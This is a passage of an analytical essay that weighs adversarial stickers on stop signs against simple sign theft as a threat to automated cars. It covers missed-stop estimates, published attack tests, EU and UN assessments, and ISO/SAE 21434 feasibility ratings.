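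This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out other manufacturers and its mileage data count FSD only on Tesla's newer hardware. The share could also be several times higher in a suburb with many Teslas. But nobody has shown that a sticker fools current versions of FSD.

The numbers of missed stops are then

stolen sign = 1,000 × 1 × [(1 − *s*) × 0.05 + *s* × 0.5]

sign with a sticker = 1,000 × 10 × *s* × 0.5 × 0.5

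The first formula assumes that supervising drivers fail to step in half the time even when the sign is missing. They would probably fail more often without a sign to remind them, so this assumption also makes the sticker look more dangerous by comparison.

The table gives the results for different values of *s*. The last two columns assume that a map makes 80% of the automated cars stop anyway.

| Vehicles that act on camera-read signs | Stolen, no map | Sticker, no map | Stolen, with map | Sticker, with map |
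|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 50 | 0.75 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 54.5 | 25 | 50.5 | 5 |
| 5% | 72.5 | 125 | 52.5 | 25 |
| 20% | 140 | 500 | 60 | 100 |

At the current estimate of 0.03%, the stolen sign causes about 67 times as many missed stops as the sticker. If one in 1,000 missed stops leads to a crash, the expected number of crashes is 0.05 for the stolen sign and 0.00075 for the sticker. The stolen sign is worse at any crash rate, as long as automated cars and human drivers are equally likely to crash after missing a sign.

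Making the sticker more effective hardly changes the result. Even if it fooled every car and no supervising driver stepped in, it would cause only 3 missed stops. It would have to stay up for almost two years to match the theft with the original values. The assumption about human drivers matters more. If only 0.5% of them failed to stop at the unsigned junction, the theft would cause about 5 missed stops, which is still seven times as many as the sticker.

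Whether the sticker is worse than the theft depends most on the share of cars that act on camera-read signs. Without maps, the sticker is worse once that share exceeds about 2.4%. With maps that prevent 80% of the automated cars' errors, the threshold rises to about 11%, because maps protect automated cars equally well in both cases but most victims of a stolen sign are people driving without such help. If the sticker were removed after one day, when a stolen sign is replaced, it would not be worse at any share.

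Driverless cars are still too few to change the national figure. The new inquiry covers 2,895 Waymos. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the regulator puts Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. But these cars are concentrated in a few cities. If they make up 1% of the traffic at one junction, no other automated cars pass, and they have no map and no driver to step in, a sticker that fools half of them causes 50 missed stops in ten days. A stolen sign causes about 60 in one day. If maps prevent 95% of the driverless cars' errors, the sticker causes 2.5 missed stops over the same ten days, and the theft causes about 50 in its one day.

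## Have published threat estimates treated the attack realistically?

Few published estimates examine whether the attack would lead to a crash. Researchers usually show that a program misreads a sign and then mention accidents as a possible result. Official assessments describe the harm but include little about who would want to cause it. The car industry's method for rating attacks does include their difficulty, and it mostly supports the view that a sticker adds little to the harm anyone can cause by removing the sign.

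### The argument of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) gave an early statement of the threat in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They wrote that subtle changes could make a car's software mistake a stop sign for a minimum speed limit sign, which "could lead to fatal car accidents". They thought this unlikely in practice because a moving car's camera captures the sign from many distances, and a pattern that works at one distance may fail at another.

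To test this, they computed patterns against the YOLO detector for 100 photographs of real stop signs, printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre, the detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered with one of the methods. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27% respectively. The pattern made almost no difference at 1.5 metres, but the detector was already missing most of the clean signs.

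By contrast, a coarser pattern, computed for a sign classifier, worked better at the longer distance. The detection rate for altered signs was 70% of the rate for clean ones at half a metre and 23% at 1.5 metres, though this comparison used only 30 signs. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance, and that a car's controller would make the right decision most of the time.

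Later in 2017, the same group objected that the original sticker signs did not fool two standard detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues answered in 2018 with signs that did. Their method allowed for changes in the sign's size, position and perspective, and their program lowered the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the picture. The new signs worked from up to 30 feet (about 9 metres) away.

One pattern could fool a detector from a range of distances, but all of them were too close for a car travelling at 30 mph to brake in time. Neither side of the debate measured crashes, and later simulations by Wang and colleagues support part of each argument.

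### What the attack papers leave out

A realistic threat estimate needs an attacker with a reason to act. In their 2018 introduction, Eykholt and colleagues describe the attacker only as someone who alters a sign so that a car ignores or misreads it. They don't say who would want to do this or why. *The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, doesn't identify an attacker or a motive in its introduction either. It warns there that misread signs could lead to "intolerable risks" and cites Tesla's Full Self-Driving as an example of a system that relies on cameras.

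*The Outline of Deception* lists four sensible criteria for an effective attack: a high success rate, repeatability, low cost and stealth. The researchers also recognize that a sticker has to stay on display for a long time. But when they discuss cost, they compare stickers with projectors and lasers, which are expensive and sensitive to lighting. Stickers would compare less favorably with a wrench, which a vandal could use to remove the sign.

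For each of seven tests of sign attacks, the table shows whether the researchers used a real car, whether they compared the attack with something plain, and what was the last step towards harm that they measured.

| Test | Production car? | Plain or random comparison | Last outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues (2019) | Yes | None, only clean signs | Sign reader's output |
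| McAfee (2020) | Yes | Plain tape on the cars, random stickers in the laboratory | Car accelerating |
| Wang and colleagues' road test (2025) | Yes | None reported | Dashboard display |
| Etim and Szefer (2025) | No | Plain rectangles, but only in computed positions | Classifier's answer |
| DiffSign (2025) | Yes | Pictures made without the detector's score, in digital tests only | Dashboard display; car stopping in a simulator |
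| *The Outline of Deception* (2025) | No | None reported | Classifier's answer |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues (2026) | No | Ordinary stop sign | Car stopping in a simulator |

Only McAfee tried a plain alteration on a production car and observed how the car's speed changed. None of the seven tests appears to have included a comparison with removing or covering the sign, or an estimate of how many crashes would follow. Gilmer and colleagues had argued for that comparison in 2018, and five of the seven tests date from 2025 or 2026.

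Seven tests can't represent the whole field, and these probably make it look more realistic than it is, since more than half used real cars. The omissions are understandable because most of these researchers wanted to show that a weakness exists, which only requires comparison with a clean sign. But the success rate is misleading when quoted as a measure of danger on the road.

### Official assessments

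In 2021, the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the Joint Research Centre jointly published *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues. The report describes five hypothetical attacks. In one, someone alters road signs or lane markings with stickers, paint or projected light. The report rates this attack as follows.

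| Aspect | Rating |
|---|---|
| Harm | Medium to high |
| Ease of detection | Anywhere from easy to hard |
| Spread to other cars | Low, because it affects only cars that pass the sign |
| Recovery | Medium; hours once somebody has found the alteration |

The report rates the attack low for spread, which is realistic, and rates attacks through a manufacturer's servers high. Its rating for detection covers every possible answer, so a manufacturer learns nothing from it. The report doesn't rate likelihood, give a motive, or mention that an attacker could cause the same harm by taking the sign down.

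Dede and colleagues accept that such attacks are complex, particularly if people are not to notice them, but argue that the "dire consequences" should still encourage manufacturers to build defences. This reasoning depends only on how bad the harm would be, so it applies equally to a stolen stop sign.

For the report's own demonstration, the researchers trained a detector on German road signs and then changed a few pixels on a sign in an existing photograph, as a sticker would. The detector still found the "keep right" sign but labelled it "priority road". They did not print the pattern or put it in front of a camera, but two of them, Hamon and Junklewitz, did so in their 2023 study.

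Regulators have been less specific. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. Many countries apply it, but the United States does not. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, and altered road signs are not among them. The nearest entries are false radio messages, interference with sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex's example of such manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

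A manufacturer can't ignore signs, because the regulation also requires it to assess "any other relevant risk", but the manufacturer decides what is relevant. UNECE's *UN R155* (2026) summarizes changes to the list that Britain proposed in April 2026, and the threats it names are again false messages, malicious code and unauthorized access.

### How the industry's method rates a stop sign

Carmakers commonly assess such risks with ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard defines risk by how easily an attacker could succeed, which it calls attack feasibility, and how much harm would result. It does not prescribe one way of rating feasibility, but its annex gives three example methods, which Breier and Hou (2026) explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. The most detailed method adds up points for five factors.

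| Factor | Easiest level (0 points) | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day | More than six months (19 points) |
| Expertise | Layperson | Several experts (8 points) |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | Strictly confidential (11 points) |
| Opportunity for access | Unlimited | Difficult (10 points) |
| Equipment | Standard | Several custom-made tools (9 points) |

A low total means an easy attack. Attack feasibility is rated high for totals up to 13 points, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24 and very low for 25 or more.

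The standard's worked example is a headlamp system, and Breier and Hou apply the method to electronics inside the car, so the points for road signs below are estimates. These estimates assume that a roadside sign is easy to reach (1 point) and that designing a new sticker requires specialized equipment, including a car to test (4 points).

| Factor | Removing the sign | New sticker, starting from scratch | New sticker, with a published method and a coding agent | Copy of a sticker proven on the target car |
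|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 28 | 12 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High | High |

Removing the sign gets a high rating on any reasonable choice of points, but the sticker's rating depends almost entirely on what the attacker starts with. The third column assumes the attacker finds a working design within a month. If the search took five weeks, the time score would rise from 4 to 17 and the rating would fall from high to very low. The last column describes something not publicly available for stop signs, because Wang and colleagues did not reveal which car their stickers fooled.

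Breier and Hou found similar jumps in ratings for attacks on car electronics. One of their examples received every rating from very low to high, depending on whether somebody had already published the attack and how much access the attacker had. They recommend rating an attack as if the attacker were repeating a known method, since cars can stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. By that rule, a manufacturer should not rely on a "very low" rating for stickers.

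An earlier study of machine-learning models in automated driving concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort. The sign ratings have this problem because their total doesn't show how much harder it is to check that a sticker works.

Another example method in the standard rates attacks only by how the attacker reaches the target, and it gives any attack that needs physical access a very low rating. An analyst who counted reaching a roadside sign as physical access would have to give the same rating to an attack with an adversarial sticker and an attack with a wrench.

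### When the easiest attack decides the rating

A car can miss a stop sign for several reasons, so the threat rating depends on how the method combines them. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) both rate a threat by its easiest attack. According to Breier and Hou, the standard offers this approach as an example, not a rule.

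A manufacturer that follows the example will already rate the threat of a car entering a junction without stopping as highly feasible, because someone could remove the sign. Adding a sticker to the list of possible attacks can't raise that rating, whichever column of the table applies.

According to Breier and Hou, an easier attack makes a harder one irrelevant if the easier attack is no harder on any of the five factors and can cause all the same harms. Removing the sign meets the first condition against every sticker in the table, and it meets the second when the harm is that a car simply fails to stop. This is a more exact form of Gilmer and colleagues' argument about the fallen sign, which can fail if a sticker causes harms that removal can't.

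A sticker that makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign may have effects that removing the stop sign can't, such as making the car speed up. An appearing attack should be compared instead with an ordinary stop sign put up in the wrong place. Sparing human drivers lets the attacker choose victims but adds no new kind of harm, so the sticker gets no extra weight for it under this method.

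The method also leaves out how many cars pass before anyone repairs the sign. It rates only how severe a harm is and how easily someone could cause it. In the junction example from the previous section, the sticker caused more missed stops than stealing the sign would have once about 2.4% of vehicles relied on camera-read signs without maps. The feasibility rating would be the same above and below that threshold. Basing the rating on the easiest attack is therefore a reasonable shortcut today, but it could hide a growing risk later.

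A more basic difficulty is that which attacks count depends on how the analyst words the threat. The standard covers the electronics in a vehicle and describes a threat as a possible cause of damage to the security of something in the vehicle. If the analyst writes the threat as "the sign reader gives a wrong answer", removing the sign doesn't count, because the sign reader has made no mistake. If the analyst writes "the car does not learn that it has to stop", removing the sign and putting a sticker on it both count. An engineer who chooses the narrower wording could follow the method correctly and never compare the two.

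Under the UN regulation, approval authorities test a sample of a car's security measures and concentrate on risks the manufacturer has rated high. If the manufacturer rates the risk from stickers as very low, it is less likely that anybody will test the car against them.

### Has anyone done it on a public road?

In 2021, Dede and colleagues wrote that the evidence on attacks against AI in cars was limited to theory and to experiments in laboratories and other controlled settings. In their summary, they also say they present real-world cases of cars "fooled by attackers", but the attackers in those cases were researchers. The examples include McAfee's tape, the road test by Morgulis and colleagues, and a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent that set off a Tesla's wipers with an image on a screen. None involves a malicious sign on a public road.

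That assessment is more than five years old, and it is hard to say what has happened since. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor attacks on their vehicles and report the results to the authorities at least once a year, including relevant information on new attacks, but it does not require anyone to publish these reports. Public crash databases and news archives could contain a case only if somebody had examined the sign, recognized the pattern and written it down.

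Even a thorough search that found no attacks would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened. It would be stronger evidence for attacks meant to embarrass a manufacturer, because those attackers need publicity and would presumably release a video. The evidence would be weakest for attacks by someone who wanted a crash to look like a software fault.

### Why study the attack anyway?

The best reason to study adversarial signs may be to understand accidental failures. Dede and colleagues point out that these failures and deliberate attacks stem from the same technical problems. Sign-recognition systems already do worse when an obstacle or an ordinary sticker covers part of a sign, or when direct sunlight or heavy rain makes it hard to see. An attacker computes a pattern to exploit a weakness that dirt or damage might expose by chance. Researchers who added a plain sticker to their tests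 would learn about both attacks and accidental failures.

The attacks also reveal which features networks use. Despite their doubts, Lu and colleagues expected that a pattern that could fool a detector under most viewing conditions would offer important insights into how the detector represents objects. DiffSign's results on shape, colour and text are one example, and manufacturers can use them even if no one ever attacks their cars.

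The other reason is preparation. Dede and colleagues expected that more automated cars could "quickly change this picture", and a car sold today may still be on the road when many more vehicles depend on cameras to find stop signs. Finding a weakness before then gives manufacturers time to correct it while a driver can still brake. Some precautions are useful even if the attack never comes. For example, the report recommends comparing what the camera sees with a stored map, which, unlike training a network to resist computed patterns, can also help when someone has stolen a stop sign.
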